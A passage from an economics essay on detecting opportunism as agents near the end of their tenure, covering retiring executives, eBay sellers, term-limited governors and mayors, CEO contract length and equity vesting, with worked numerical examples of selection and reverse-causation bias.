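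Some researchers instead measure research as a share of sales, which builds the 5 percent rule into the measurement. This can mislead in the other direction. If sales rise from $1,000 million to $1,200 million and research rises from $50 million to $55 million, the share falls from 5 to 4.6 percent although the firm is spending more. Ramanan and Gong's figures for Eli Lilly, which fall and then rebound to 21.13 percent under the next chief executive, are also shares of sales. The rebound hints that the departing executive had cut research, but does not establish it without the dollar amounts.

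A deeper objection to adjusting for performance is that opportunism may itself cause the poor performance. Suppose an executive two years from retirement stops dealing with customers' complaints. Customers leave, sales fall from $1,000 million to $800 million, and research falls from $50 million to $40 million under the usual rule. The equation again gives a *g* of zero because it adjusts for the fall in sales, but this time the executive's short horizon caused the whole $10 million cut.

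Adjusting for sales can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose firms spend 5 percent of sales on research, plus $5 million if they are in a strong market, where more projects are worth funding. An executive about to leave neglects a firm in a strong market, and its sales fall from $1,000 million to $900 million. A researcher compares it with a firm that also has $900 million in sales but whose executive is staying. This second firm is well run but in a weak market.

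| $ million | Departing executive, strong market | Staying executive, weak market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 900 | 900 |
| Research at 5 percent of sales | 45 | 45 |
| Extra research in a strong market | 5 | 0 |
| **Total research** | **50** | **45** |

Matching on sales has paired a badly run firm with an unlucky one, so the departing executive appears to have raised research spending by $5 million. Without his neglect the firm would have spent $55 million, so he lowered it by $5 million.

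How serious this is depends on the form of opportunism. Neglecting customers reduces sales, so adjusting for sales will hide it. Cutting research to earn a bonus raises short-run profit, which makes the firm look healthier than it is. Adjusting for ordinary profit would then also be misleading, because that profit includes the gain from the cut. Liu and Liu avoid this by measuring profit before research expenses. Observers can also check profit after research expenses. If an executive is cutting research for his bonus, this profit should hold up in the year of the cut, whereas under reverse causation it should already have been falling.

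Researchers can also adjust for factors an executive can hardly influence, such as industry-wide sales, or for the firm's performance before he could have known when he would leave. If every competitor lost a fifth of its sales in the same year, slacking by the executive is unlikely to be the reason. These adjustments miss bad luck that hits a single firm, such as a fire at its main factory, so researchers have to find out why sales fell to classify that loss correctly.

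The order of events also helps distinguish reverse causation from opportunism. In reverse causation, sales fall first, then the budget, and the decision that the executive should leave comes last. In the usual account of opportunism before retirement, the executive knows his departure date before either falls. A researcher therefore needs the date on which he learned he was leaving, which may be years before the departure or the same day. Even that date is not decisive, because an executive who sees sales collapse may guess that the board will fire him and start putting his own interests first. Poor performance then shortens his horizon, which makes performance worse.

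### A decline that begins years before closure

Firms often begin to fall behind long before they close, a pattern economists call the "shadow of death". Griliches and Regev described it among Israeli firms, whose productivity (how much they produced from a given amount of labor, equipment and materials) was already weak several years before exit. Kiyota and Takizawa reported a similar pattern in Japan, as did Carreira and Teixeira in Portugal.

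The last-period argument can't easily explain how the trouble began if it started five years before closure. Suppose a shop owes a customer a $20 refund, and a satisfied customer brings in $2 of profit a month. With 60 months left, refusing the refund saves $20 but loses up to $120. Refusing becomes profitable only when fewer than ten months remain. Even an owner who knew the closing date five years ahead would make more money by being honest for the first four years, and most owners of failing shops don't know the date that early.

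Opportunism could still appear later in the decline, even without a fixed closing date. If *s* is the chance that the shop survives each month, the customer's future business is worth

$$2s + 2s^2 + 2s^3 + \cdots = \frac{2s}{1-s}$$

dollars. At a survival chance of 99 percent a month this comes to $198, and the owner pays the refund. At 90 percent it comes to $18, and keeping the $20 is slightly more profitable. A shop that is slowly failing could cross that line months before anyone decides to close it. The decline would then have two parts with different causes, and an average over the whole five years would blur them together.

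Cutting research during a long decline can also be sensible. The $10 million project from the retiring executive's firm earned $3 million a year from the third year to the tenth. If such a project becomes worthless when the firm closes, a firm with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year can expect about $17 million from it and should go ahead. A firm with an 80 percent chance can expect only about $6 million and should not. If nobody else could use the results, the second firm's decision to skip the project is efficient wind-down, even though the firm may stay open for several more years.

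Miyakawa, Oikawa and Ueda have built a model in which declining firms cut research and leave the market slowly. In such a decline, weak prospects lead a firm to cut research, the cuts leave it further behind, and eventually it closes. Its accounts would show research cuts before the exit even though no one had acted opportunistically.

A firm that always performed worse than its competitors is a case of selection, so evidence for reverse causation has to include a decline in the firm's performance relative to its own past, preferably after an event that explains the decline. Researchers also need to count the firms that suffered similar declines and recovered. If they start from a list of closures, they will miss these firms and overestimate how often a decline leads to closure.

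The shadow of death therefore makes opportunism an unlikely explanation for the start of a long decline, but it does not rule out opportunism in the last few months.

### How a bad rating can lead to exit on eBay

eBay sellers are a good case for studying those last months because their reputations are public. After a sale, the buyer can rate the seller positive, neutral or negative, and anyone can read the history. Cabral and Hortacsu collected the records of 819 sellers of laptops, collectible coins and Beanie Baby toys between October 2002 and March 2003. About 41 percent of the sales they could check had received a rating. Since the chance of getting one did not depend noticeably on the seller's record, they used ratings to trace sales over time. They counted neutral ratings as negative, because eBay users seemed to regard them that way.

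The published version of the study reports that weekly sales growth fell from 5 percent to minus 8 percent after a seller's first negative rating. An earlier version, from 2006, reports results separately by product, based on the four weeks before and after.

| Product | Weekly sales growth before first negative | Weekly sales growth after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laptops | 7.1% | −6.8% |
| Silver coin sets | 6.9% | −7.5% |
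| Gold coins | 9.0% | −3.9% |
| Beanie Babies | 14.2% | −4.3% |

A laptop seller with 100 sales a week would have about 133 a week after four more weeks at the old growth rate, and about 76 at the new one. Later negative ratings had no comparable effect.

The rating may not have caused this fall. A seller who expected business to decline could have stopped making an effort, or illness could have damaged both service and sales. Cabral and Hortacsu checked this by looking at buyers who clicked "negative" by mistake and left a comment such as "Good transaction." In 41 cases where a seller's first negative was such a mistake, weekly sales growth still fell, from about 14 percent to minus 12 percent. Service had presumably been fine in those sales, so a damaged record seems able to reduce sales by itself. The sample is small, but this is some of the study's best evidence on causation.

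Further complaints then came sooner. Sellers averaged 241 rated sales before their first negative and another 189 before their second, and the published study reports a 25 percent increase in speed. Cabral and Hortacsu concluded that the sellers had changed, after testing several versions of the idea that buyers had become readier to complain about someone who already had a negative. Buyers who left the first negative were no more critical in general than those who left later ones, and sellers were no more likely to retaliate against the first. A student who read pairs of comments without knowing their order thought the second was nastier 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce.

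When Cabral and Hortacsu checked again in January 2004, 256 of the 819 sellers had gone. Of these, 152 had made no transactions for 45 days and 104 no longer had a valid account. Sellers with worse records were more likely to exit, but the link was clearer for positive ratings than for negative ones, where it was not statistically significant when all products were combined. The predicted chance of exit fell from about 60 percent for a seller with three positive ratings to about 20 percent for one with 55. Since sellers collect positive ratings as they make sales, this may mostly show that small or new sellers leave more often.

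To see what happened just before exit, they looked at the last 25 sales of sellers who had stopped trading and whose records were still available. On average, 4.38 percent of the ratings for these sales were negative, 2.7 times the rate of 1.61 percent over the sellers' whole histories. This increase is much larger than the 44 percent rise in negative ratings before exit that later papers sometimes cite. In the 2006 version, the 44 percent figure describes one seller with 22,755 positive ratings, who received 11 negatives in her last 25 sales.

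Cabral and Hortacsu called an exit "opportunistic" when the negative rate in the last 25 sales was more than twice the lifetime rate. Sellers who already had more negatives in May 2003 were more likely to exit this way. But calling these exits opportunistic assumes the seller's intent, which is what an observer would want to find out. A seller who was hospitalized before shipping 25 orders could easily meet the definition.

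Their model shows how a bad rating can lead a seller to make less effort even when the seller has no planned closing date. Good sellers always satisfy the buyer, while bad sellers do so with probability *α* if they make an effort, which costs *e*, and with a lower probability *β* if they don't. Buyers can't see which type a seller is, so they bid based on the seller's record. A bad seller can pass for a good one until the first negative rating, which reveals the seller's type because good sellers never get one.

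Let *π*(*v*) be the seller's profit per sale when buyers expect to be satisfied with probability *v*, and let *δ* be the weight the seller gives to the next period compared with this one. If a long clean record has made buyers almost certain that the seller is good, their condition for effort to pay can be written as

$$\frac{\delta(\alpha-\beta)\,[\pi(1)-e-\pi(\beta)]}{1-\alpha\delta} > e$$

The left side is what the seller gains from effort because it makes the clean record more likely to survive. Suppose effort costs $2 and raises the chance of a satisfied buyer from 50 to 70 percent. A sale earns $20 when buyers fully trust the seller and $10 when they expect no effort, and *δ* is 0.9. The clean record is worth about $21.60 in future profit, so spending $2 on effort earns the seller about $3.90.

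After the first negative rating, a bad seller can earn at best $14 from a sale, because even if buyers believe the seller is making an effort, they expect only a 70 percent chance of satisfaction. With $14 instead of $20, the return on effort falls to about 97 cents. The seller stops trying, buyers expect this, and profit settles at $10. More negative ratings follow, but they do little further harm to sales because buyers learn nothing new from them.

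The model does not include a decision to exit, but one is easy to add. If the seller could earn $12 by spending the same time elsewhere, eBay is the better choice while the record is clean, since it brings in $18 after the cost of effort. Once profit falls to $10, the seller leaves. A bad rating therefore leads to less effort, then more bad ratings, then an exit. Someone who looked only at the last 25 sales would see a seller behaving badly just before leaving, although the seller began cutting effort because of the rating, not because of a plan to leave.

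It is not obvious whether this counts as opportunism. After a seller's first negative feedback, buyers in the model expect poor service and pay less, so on average they get what they pay for. Before that, they overpay a bad seller, because they bid as if satisfaction were almost certain but are satisfied 70 percent of the time. On the real eBay, though, a seller who takes the money and never sends the laptop has broken a promise, even if the buyer got a discount.

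The same equation suggests a way to recognize sellers who planned to leave. These sellers place little value on the future, so their *δ* is low. When *δ* is 0.6, effort earns only about $1.66 even with a perfect record, which is less than the $2 it costs. If a seller planned to exit, service should therefore collapse while the record is still good. If a damaged record caused the exit, service should worsen after the first bad rating, and the decision to leave should come later.

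Sellers with more negatives were likelier to have a bad final stretch, which suggests that the damaged record was the cause, though these sellers may also have been worse all along. The seller with 22,755 positives seems more likely to have planned her exit, since she had only 54 negatives before her last 25 sales and then nearly half of those sales went wrong. But an accident could have produced the same abrupt change. Cabral and Hortacsu give the example of a seller who moves farther from a UPS shipping station, then starts shipping late and receiving complaints. They note that anecdotes suggest many sellers cheat buyers and leave, but they do not think their data can separate those sellers from the unlucky ones.

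## Differences between those who leave and those who stay

The eBay sellers whose last 25 sales went badly may have been worse sellers from the start. A gap between leavers and stayers can arise without anyone changing. Suppose a company has 100 managers, of whom 50 always score 90 in their annual review and 50 always score 70. In one year, 10 percent of the higher scorers and 30 percent of the lower scorers leave.

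| | Managers who always score 90 | Managers who always score 70 | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leavers | 5 | 15 | 75 |
| Stayers | 45 | 35 | 81.25 |

The leavers score 6.25 points below the stayers entirely because of the different exit rates. Nobody's work got worse, and the gap would appear even if nobody knew in advance that they would leave. If 20 percent of each group had left, leavers and stayers would both have averaged 80.

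Selection can also hide a real decline. Suppose that 100 governors serve a first term, in which half score 90 and half score 70, and voters re-elect only those who scored 90. The law bars a third term, so the re-elected governors relax and their scores fall to 80. The average is then 80 in both first and last terms. A researcher comparing these averages would conclude that a last term makes no difference, although every governor who reached one got worse. If their scores had fallen by only five points, last-term governors would have averaged 85 and looked better than first-term ones.

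Approval ratings of real governors show a similar pattern. *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) studies 93 spells in office under two-term limits, mostly since 1978. It measures performance by the share of survey respondents with an opinion who called the governor excellent or good. Among governors who won a second term, the average rating fell from 59.9 in the first term to 57.9 in the second, a drop too small to be statistically significant. The average across all first terms was only 55.3, because it includes governors who did not win a second term, so comparing all first terms with all second terms shows a rise instead.

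### Following the same person

Following the same people over time, as Cazier did with chief executives, removes lasting differences between them. Subtracting a person's early score from a late one cancels that person's usual level, even if the researcher cannot measure it. The remainder is the effect of the approaching end plus the difference in luck between the two years.

That leftover luck matters when it also affects who leaves. Suppose a manager who always scored 90 falls ill, scores 75 and resigns. Comparing his scores over time shows a 15-point drop before he left, but none of it was a response to his coming exit.

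Similarly, voters re-elect governors partly for lucky results, and the luck doesn't usually repeat, so re-elected governors tend to do worse even if they work as hard as before. In the model that Aruoba and colleagues fitted to their data, the ratings of re-elected governors fall by 4.6 points between terms. Their estimates imply that about 15 percent of these governors stop making an effort that had added 21 points to their ratings, which explains roughly three points of the fall. The other point and a half comes from first-term luck that didn't repeat.

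### Scores that leavers never receive

A researcher who tracks a company's average instead of individual managers runs into survivorship bias. Suppose the 100 managers keep leaving at the same rates for five years and the company replaces none of them. About 38 remain, most of them from the stronger group, and the average has risen from 80 to 85.6 even though no manager has improved. If every manager had lost a point a year, the average would still have risen to 80.6.

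As with the landlord's lottery, random assignment does not solve this problem if people leave after the draw. Suppose a company picks 100 of 200 managers at random, tells them that their jobs will end in two years, and after one year reviews everyone from both groups who is still there.

| | Told that the job will end | Not told |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Still there after a year | 80 | 90 |
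| Average score of those still there | 75 | 80 |

More people quit in one group than in the other, so the five-point difference mixes the effect of the news with the effect of who quit.

One remedy is to bound the effect by giving the missing managers the lowest and highest scores they could have received had they stayed. If scores run from 0 to 100, the average for all 100 managers who heard the news would be between 60 and 80, and the average for the others would be between 72 and 82. The news could therefore have lowered performance by as much as 22 points or raised it by as much as 8. These bounds require almost no assumptions, but they don't show whether performance fell. If past reviews make it reasonable to assume that every missing score would have been between 70 and 90, the bounds narrow to a fall of between 1 and 7 points, but the finding that performance fell then depends on that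 assumption.

Another remedy is to compare only the managers who would have stayed with or without the news. If hearing the news never leads anyone to stay who would otherwise have quit, the 80 who stayed after hearing it would have stayed anyway. Because drawing lots made the groups alike, about 80 of the 90 stayers in the other group would also have stayed either way, and the other ten or so would have quit if they had heard the news.

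Nobody knows which ten managers to drop, so the researcher tries both extremes. Suppose 45 of those 90 managers score 90 and 45 score 70. Dropping ten high scorers lowers the average to 78.75, and dropping ten low scorers raises it to 81.25. Among managers who would have stayed either way, the news therefore lowered the average score by 3.75 to 6.25 points.

This range is narrower partly because it leaves out managers who quit on hearing the news, and those managers may have been the most willing to exploit a short horizon. The method also fails if the company pays a bonus for staying until the end, since some managers will then stay only because they heard the news.

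### What biologists do about selective disappearance

Biologists who study aging also face survivor bias, which they call selective disappearance, because weak animals die young and drop out of the sample. Van de Pol and Verhulst (2006), in *Age‐Dependent Traits*, noted that most studies compared animals of different ages, which mixes up how individuals change as they age with which individuals survive.

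Sanghvi, Ivimey-Cook and colleagues describe the remedy that van de Pol and Verhulst proposed in *A comparison of methods to assess selective disappearance and quantify ageing*. The researcher adds each animal's lifespan, or its age when last recorded, to an equation that already includes its current age. The lifespan term captures the average difference between short-lived and long-lived animals, so the age term measures change within individuals. For managers, total tenure could take the place of lifespan.

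The correction works if short-lived and long-lived animals differ by the same amount at every age. Sanghvi and colleagues ran simulations in which animals that died early also aged differently. Uncorrected averages often missed the true path by more than 50 percent, and the standard correction was also biased. They recommend letting the effect of age vary with lifespan, which reduced the error to 10 percent or less in middle and late life. When they reanalyzed data on fruit flies, longer-lived females had fewer offspring on average, but their fertility declined more gradually.

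Exit data pose a further problem that more flexible equations do not solve. A manager's years left equal the total stay minus the years already served, so adding the years left to an equation that already includes the other two provides no new information. A steady decline as the exit approaches would then look like some mixture of growing stale in the job and lasting differences between people with short and long stays. To measure a steady response to the approaching exit, it helps to have people who have served equally long but have different amounts of time left.

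### US governors who can and cannot run again

Term limits allow a comparison between officials who must leave and those who may stay, because a first-term governor can run again in some states but not in others. In *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, Besley and Case (1995) used data from 1950 to 1986 to compare US governors who could run again with those barred by a term limit. They found that taxes, spending and other policies changed when a Democratic governor faced a binding limit, and that the resulting cycle lowered state income.

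*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) reports that the effect of term limits gradually disappeared when the same two economists added data up to the mid-1990s. The two suspected an omitted variable, which Alt and colleagues thought was the governors' competence. More than half of the governors barred from running again in the original sample were serving under a one-term limit, so voters had never had a chance to judge them in office. Later, most barred governors were in their second term and had already won re-election. A single category for governors who cannot run again therefore combines those whom voters had re-elected with those whom voters had never judged in office.

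Alt and colleagues therefore divided governors into four cells.

| | Can run again | Cannot run again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First term** | New, with a reason to please voters | New, without that reason |
| **Second term** | Re-elected, with a reason to please voters | Re-elected, without that reason |

Comparing governors within a row isolates the effect of incentives, because they have spent the same time in office. Those in the right-hand column have the same eligibility, so comparing them with each other isolates the effect of competence.

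A simple model shows why comparing first and last terms in a state with a two-term limit isolates neither. Only competent governors can deliver good results. They always do so if they make an effort, and with probability *γ* if they don't. A share *μ* of newcomers are competent, and voters re-elect a governor only after a good result. Changing circumstances can make a competent governor ineffective, with probability *ε* in her first term and *ε*² in her second. Let *F* be the share of competent first-term governors who find re-election worth the effort under a two-term limit. The last column gives an example with *μ* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.6 and *F* = 0.5.

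| Governor | Chance of a good result | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First term, cannot run again | *μ*(1 − *ε*)*γ* | 27% |
| First term, can run once more | *μ*(1 − *ε*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*γ*] | 36% |
| Second term, cannot run again | (1 − *ε*²)*γ* | 59% |
| Second term, no term limit | 1 − *ε*² | 99% |

In the state with a two-term limit, results improve from 36 to 59 percent between the first and last terms, even though the re-elected governors have stopped making an effort. The incentive effect also differs between the two groups in this example. It is 9 points for newcomers and 40 points for re-elected governors, partly because effort helps only competent people and more of the re-elected governors are competent.

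Alt and colleagues based their main estimates on 14 states that replaced one-term limits with two-term limits between 1965 and 1992. They compared governors with first-term governors who could not run again.

| Outcome | First term, can run again (incentives) | Second term, cannot run again (competence) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending per person | 5% lower | 4% lower |
| Taxes per person | 4% lower | 3% lower |
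| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the effect of competence on growth. The two columns are so similar that comparing first and last terms under a two-term limit would show almost no difference. Spending, for instance, differs by less than 1 percent because the re-elected governors' competence offsets their weaker incentives. This can explain why the original result faded as states changed their rules.

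Alt and colleagues count low taxes and spending as good performance, reasoning that voters punish governors who let either grow quickly. That is debatable, since a governor who spends more on schools in her last term may be serving the state well. Economic growth and borrowing costs are less ambiguous measures.

### What the comparison of states assumes

In these 14 states, the governors limited to one term served before the rule changed, and nearly all the others served after it. The comparison therefore assumes that nothing else affecting performance changed abruptly at about the same time. Alt and colleagues adjust for permanent differences between states, national changes from year to year, and a steady trend in each state, but these adjustments would miss a sudden change.

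A state might also have dropped its one-term limit because voters liked the incumbent and wanted to keep her. She would count as a first-term governor who could run again, and her ability would look like an effect of incentives. Many states let the incumbent run, and most of those incumbents won. But when Alt and colleagues excluded governors who were in office when the limit changed, the results for taxes barely changed and the other incentive effects grew. The effect on growth, for example, rose from 0.66 to 0.82 points.

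Better candidates might also run once the job can last eight years, which would exaggerate the competence effect. Governors elected after the change had just under two more years of political experience on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because experience is an imperfect measure of ability.

Alt and colleagues cannot tell how much of governors' competence comes from selection and how much from learning, because a governor gains a second term's experience only by winning another election. They suggest looking for governors who unexpectedly gained the right to run again, for instance because a court struck down a term limit.

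Their second comparison uses 11 states that kept the same rule throughout, five with a two-term limit and six with none. Taxes were about 3 percent higher, and interest rates on state debt about 0.12 points higher, under re-elected governors who could not run again than under those who could. The effects on spending and growth were not statistically significant. Because no state changed its rule, this method in effect compares how performance changed between first and second terms in the two groups. If first-term governors without a term limit work harder because they have more terms to hope for, as the model predicts, the comparison will understate the incentive effect.

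These 11 states also provide direct evidence on selection. Economic growth was almost 0.7 points lower, and taxes about 2.5 percent higher, under first-term governors who later lost or withdrew than under those who later won. Both groups could run again, so a term limit can't explain the difference. But governors who expected to lose might have stopped trying, in which case part of the gap would be a horizon response.

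### A model of governors' effort

Aruoba and colleagues avoid comparing states with different rules. They study only governors with a two-term limit and rely on a detailed model of how governors and voters behave. Good governors work hard in any term, while bad ones do so only to win re-election. A bad governor compares the cost of hard work, *c*, as a fraction of what a term in office is worth to her, with the improvement in her chance of re-election. She works hard in her first term if

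$$c < \rho_H - \rho_L$$

where *ρ_H* and *ρ_L* are the chances of re-election after high and low effort.

They estimate that 52 percent of governors are good and that hard work raises the chance of re-election from 45 to 72 percent. They assume that costs are spread evenly between zero and one, which implies that 27 percent of bad governors work hard in their first term. They then use the model to calculate what would happen if nobody could run again.

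| | First term | Second term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating if nobody could run again | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Bad governors who work to win re-election | +2.7 | |
| Voters keeping more of the good governors | | +2.3 |
| Bad governors who win by imitating good ones, then stop | | −0.7 |
| **Average rating** | **56.7** | **55.6** |

The two averages differ by only 1.1 points, although the prospect of re-election raises first-term ratings by 2.7 points. The model also accounts for imitation, which Alt and colleagues do not measure. First-term incentives make selection less effective, because bad governors are harder for voters to spot when they work hard.

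These results require strong assumptions. Aruoba and colleagues assume that hard work has the same effect in both terms, so their estimate of selection includes whatever governors gain from experience. They assume that good governors always work hard and that bad ones gain nothing from working hard in a last term, although they acknowledge that doing well could improve a governor's later career. The results also depend on voters' ratings reflecting performance.

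The model reproduces some of the data well, including the correlation between governors' ratings in their first and second terms, which is 0.36 in the data and 0.34 in the model. It is less accurate on the change between terms, which matters most for detecting a horizon response. Re-elected governors lose 4.6 points in the model but only 2 in the data. The model also mostly fails to reproduce a few dramatic collapses in the data.

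Aruoba and colleagues checked their model against 30 governors who had a one-term limit. Those governors' ratings averaged 55.3, close to the 54.0 the model predicted. But first-term governors who could run again also averaged 55.3. A direct comparison therefore gives no evidence of an incentive effect, though 30 governors are too few to rule out an effect of 2.7 points.

### Italian mayors whose deputies run to succeed them

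Italian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, but the limit does not apply to their deputies. In *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending*, Boetti, Franzoni and colleagues (2024) studied 1,203 municipalities between 1998 and 2015. To isolate incentives under a single set of rules, they compared second-term mayors whose deputy was running to succeed them with those whose deputy was not. In the first group, the deputy still had an election to win, even though the mayor did not. To isolate competence, they compared first-term mayors who had been deputies with newcomers.

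They found that competence affected spending but incentives did not. A working paper of the same title by Boetti, Galmarini and colleagues (2023) gives detailed estimates for 1998 to 2006, when towns in the sample spent an average of €1,527 per person a year. Newcomers spent about €98 more per person than mayors who had been deputies, mostly on investment in things like schools and roads.

The finding that incentives had no effect is uncertain. Towns where the deputy was running spent €46 more per person than towns where the deputy was not, with a margin of error of about €117 either way. The theory predicts that they would spend less. An effect as large as the 5 percent for US governors would be about €75 less per person, just outside that range, but a smaller effect could easily have gone undetected. The effect may also be weaker in Italy because the mayor, who has no election ahead, still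 leads the administration.

The comparison requires that teams with a deputy in the race be as competent as the others, but parties choose which deputies to put forward. Boetti and colleagues assume in their model that a party may promote the deputy of a competent team but never the deputy of an incompetent one. This doesn't bias the comparison if, as they also assume, voters re-elect only competent teams. If voters sometimes re-elect incompetent ones, the teams with a deputy in the race will be more competent on average and should spend less even if incentives have no effect. That difference would look like an incentive effect, so it can't explain why the researchers found none.

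The competence estimate has a similar weakness. A former deputy who becomes mayor has gained experience, but has also been chosen by a party and then by the voters. Boetti and colleagues attribute the lower spending mainly to learning, and suggest that parties should expect candidates for mayor to have served as deputies first. If parties were instead promoting people who were already good at controlling costs, requiring a newcomer to spend five years as a deputy would reduce spending much less.

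## Studies that use end dates not set by performance

Many governors must by law leave after two terms, but chief executives face no such limit, so economists who study executives have to look for other end dates. A date isolates a horizon response only if it is unrelated to the agent's performance and the firm's prospects, the agent knows it early enough to act on it, and nothing else that affects the agent's behavior changes along with it.

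Few real dates meet all three. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, describe the difficulty for executives who sell shares in their own firm. In the ideal experiment, something outside the firm would force an executive to sell, and he would know about the sale in advance. A sudden need for cash can force a sale for reasons unrelated to the firm, but it gives him no time to plan. A sale he has planned for months may reflect bad news that only he knows, and that news would also be a reason to cut investment.

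The same problem arises with exits. A fatal car crash is unrelated to the firm's performance but comes without warning. An executive who resigns knows of the exit in advance but often leaves for a reason connected with the firm.

### How apparently fixed dates fail

Boards renew the executives they like, so performance can affect who reaches the end of a contract without a new one, even though the end date itself looks unrelated to performance. Suppose 100 chief executives have five-year contracts. Half run firms with many good projects and invest $60 million a year each, and the other half invest $40 million each, so the average is $50 million. After the third year, boards give new contracts to 30 of the high investors and 10 of the low ones. The 60 executives still on their old contracts invest $46.7 million on average. Average investment seems to fall by 7 percent as contracts run out,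 although no executive has cut investment.

Executives can also influence whether their contracts are renewed. In *CEO Contract Length and Contract Renewal*, Chen studied American firms that appointed chief executives between 1990 and 2017. Executives with shorter first contracts did more for social causes to impress their boards, and these efforts made renewal more likely. Executives who hope to stay can therefore improve their visible conduct as their contracts near an end.

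Contract length is itself a choice. In Vladimirov's model, boards set it by weighing the cost of replacing an executive against the risk of window dressing. Executives on short contracts may therefore already differ from those on long ones when they start.

A customary retirement age avoids some of these problems, since an executive's age does not depend on profits and everyone can see the date coming. But an executive of 64 has usually been in the job longer than one of 54 and has saved more. He may also have less energy or less patience with new technology. Any of these differences could explain a change in his behavior.

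An executive's pay may also change as his end date approaches. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, a theoretical paper by Marinovic and Varas, shows that tying pay to performance equally closely throughout a tenure encourages too much manipulation, particularly in the final years. If a board acted on this result, it would change the executive's incentives just as his horizon shortened, and a researcher would have trouble separating the effect of the new incentives from the effect of the shorter horizon.

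### Fixed-term contracts

Despite these problems, contracts give some of the most detailed evidence on executives' horizons. According to strategy+business' *How CEO Security Affects Investment Strategies*, Moqi Xu (later Groen-Xu) collected 3,717 employment contracts from 2,371 American firms between 1989 and 2008. Under fixed-term contracts, investment fell by 8 percent in the second-to-last year and another 9 percent in the last, leaving it about 16 percent below its earlier level.

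Executives on five-year contracts also spent 20 percent more on capital projects in their first year than in their last. If both sets of figures describe similar spending, almost all of the decline came in the last two years. That timing fits a horizon response better than a steady trend. The cuts did not make the firms more profitable than others, so if executives were trying to raise profits before a renewal decision, they seem to have failed.

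However, an executive may stay on after a contract ends. *The costs and benefits of long-term CEO contracts*, another paper by Xu on the same contracts, finds that the probability of a change of chief executive rises by 20 percent with each year closer to expiry. An executive with a 10 percent chance of leaving in the first year of a five-year contract would have about a 21 percent chance in the last year, so he would still probably stay.

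Boards choose contract length, so Xu used legal differences between state courts as an instrumental variable, which affects contract length but should not otherwise affect investment. Longer contracts still went with more investment when Xu used only the differences in length that the legal differences explained. The method would fail if courts that protect executives' contracts also protect lenders' and suppliers' contracts, since that could encourage investment directly.

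*CEO Contract Horizon and Innovation* (2015), by Gonzalez-Uribe and Groen-Xu, uses regulation that limits the length of executives' contracts. It estimates that an extra year of contract leads to higher-quality innovation, and finds that executives with more time left put more resources into exploratory research. A legal limit is a better source of variation in contract length than a board's choice, if no other rules took effect at the same time.

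But a longer contract also makes an executive harder to fire. Cziraki and Xu found that where a chief executive was more likely to lose his job, the firm's share price was less volatile, largely because the firm invested less. An executive may therefore avoid a project because its failure could get him fired, even if he hopes to stay for 20 years.

The type of project could help separate fear of being fired from a short horizon. A safe project that pays off in seven years has little value to someone who will be gone by then, but it poses little danger to someone afraid of being fired. A risky project that succeeds or fails within six months would deter the person afraid of being fired more than the person with a short horizon. Total investment combines both types of project, so it can't be used to tell the two motives apart.

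### Shares that vest on a date set years earlier

Executives' pay creates another kind of end date. Firms pay executives partly in shares and options that they can sell or exercise only once these vest, mostly over three to five years. Vesting is not an exit, because the executive keeps his job. But once he sells the shares, he no longer loses money if their price falls, so he has a similar reason to favor results that arrive before the vesting date.

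*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016), the final version of the study that described the ideal experiment, covers 26,724 quarterly records of American chief executives from 2006 to 2010. An average of $785,000 in equity vested per quarter, but in 62 percent of quarters none did. In simplified form, the study estimates

$$\Delta I_{it} = a_i + \beta V_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

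Here Δ*I* is the change in firm *i*'s investment from the previous quarter, as a share of its assets, and *V* is the value of the equity that vests. *X* stands for other influences, such as the firm's cash and investment opportunities and the executive's age and pay. Because each firm has its own constant *aᵢ*, the estimate compares quarters when more equity vests with quarters when less vests at the same firm.

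The estimate of *β* was negative for all five measures of investment. When vesting equity rose by one standard deviation, executives sold $140,000 more of their shares in the same quarter. Investment fell at a rate of about $1.8 million a year at a firm with the median $856 million in assets. The effect is modest, as one would expect, since executives still held an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity and would suffer if they seriously damaged the firm.

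Boards seem unlikely to have produced this pattern by scheduling equity to vest when they expected good projects to run out, because they would have had to predict a poor quarter years ahead. The result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only equity granted at least two years earlier, and when they left out grants whose vesting depended on performance.

Leaving those grants out would be harder today. ISS-Corporate's *Time for Performance* (2026) reports that awards tied to three years of performance now dominate in the United States. If shares vest because profits reached a target, the vesting date depends on performance, and cutting research spending could help the company reach that target. Researchers using recent data would have to exclude such grants and might have little left to study.

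Executives may also generally overspend, in which case concern for the share price could lead them to drop wasteful projects. Edmans and colleagues tested this in several ways and found that sales growth and operating costs did not improve when equity vested, so there was no sign of a wider drive for efficiency. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since an executive can cancel one bad project without changing anything else.

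On one broad measure of investment, the cuts were also about six times as large at firms with low institutional ownership. Large investors have more reason to look beyond the next earnings report, so an executive gains less by impressing them with a temporary rise in profits.

The most telling evidence is that investment partly recovered over the next three quarters, although the recovery was not statistically significant for every measure. An executive who cancels a project because it is wasteful has no reason to restart it after selling his shares. But Edmans and colleagues acknowledge that they could observe only how much firms invested, not whether the projects were worth the money.

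### An accounting rule that removed vesting periods

In December 2004, American standard-setters adopted FAS 123-R, an accounting rule that required firms to record stock options as an expense, including options already granted but not yet vested. Firms could avoid the expense for those unvested options by vesting them immediately, and 723 firms did so. Ladika and Sautner report in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* that this reduced chief executives' incentives from unvested equity at these firms by 78 percent.

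Firms chose whether to remove vesting periods, and those with good prospects may have been more likely to do so because they tend to pay executives in options. Ladika and Sautner therefore relied on the rule's deadline, which for each firm was the first fiscal year that began after June 15, 2005. Firms whose fiscal years ended between June and December had to comply earlier than those whose years ended between January and May. Most firms had chosen their fiscal years long before the rule existed.

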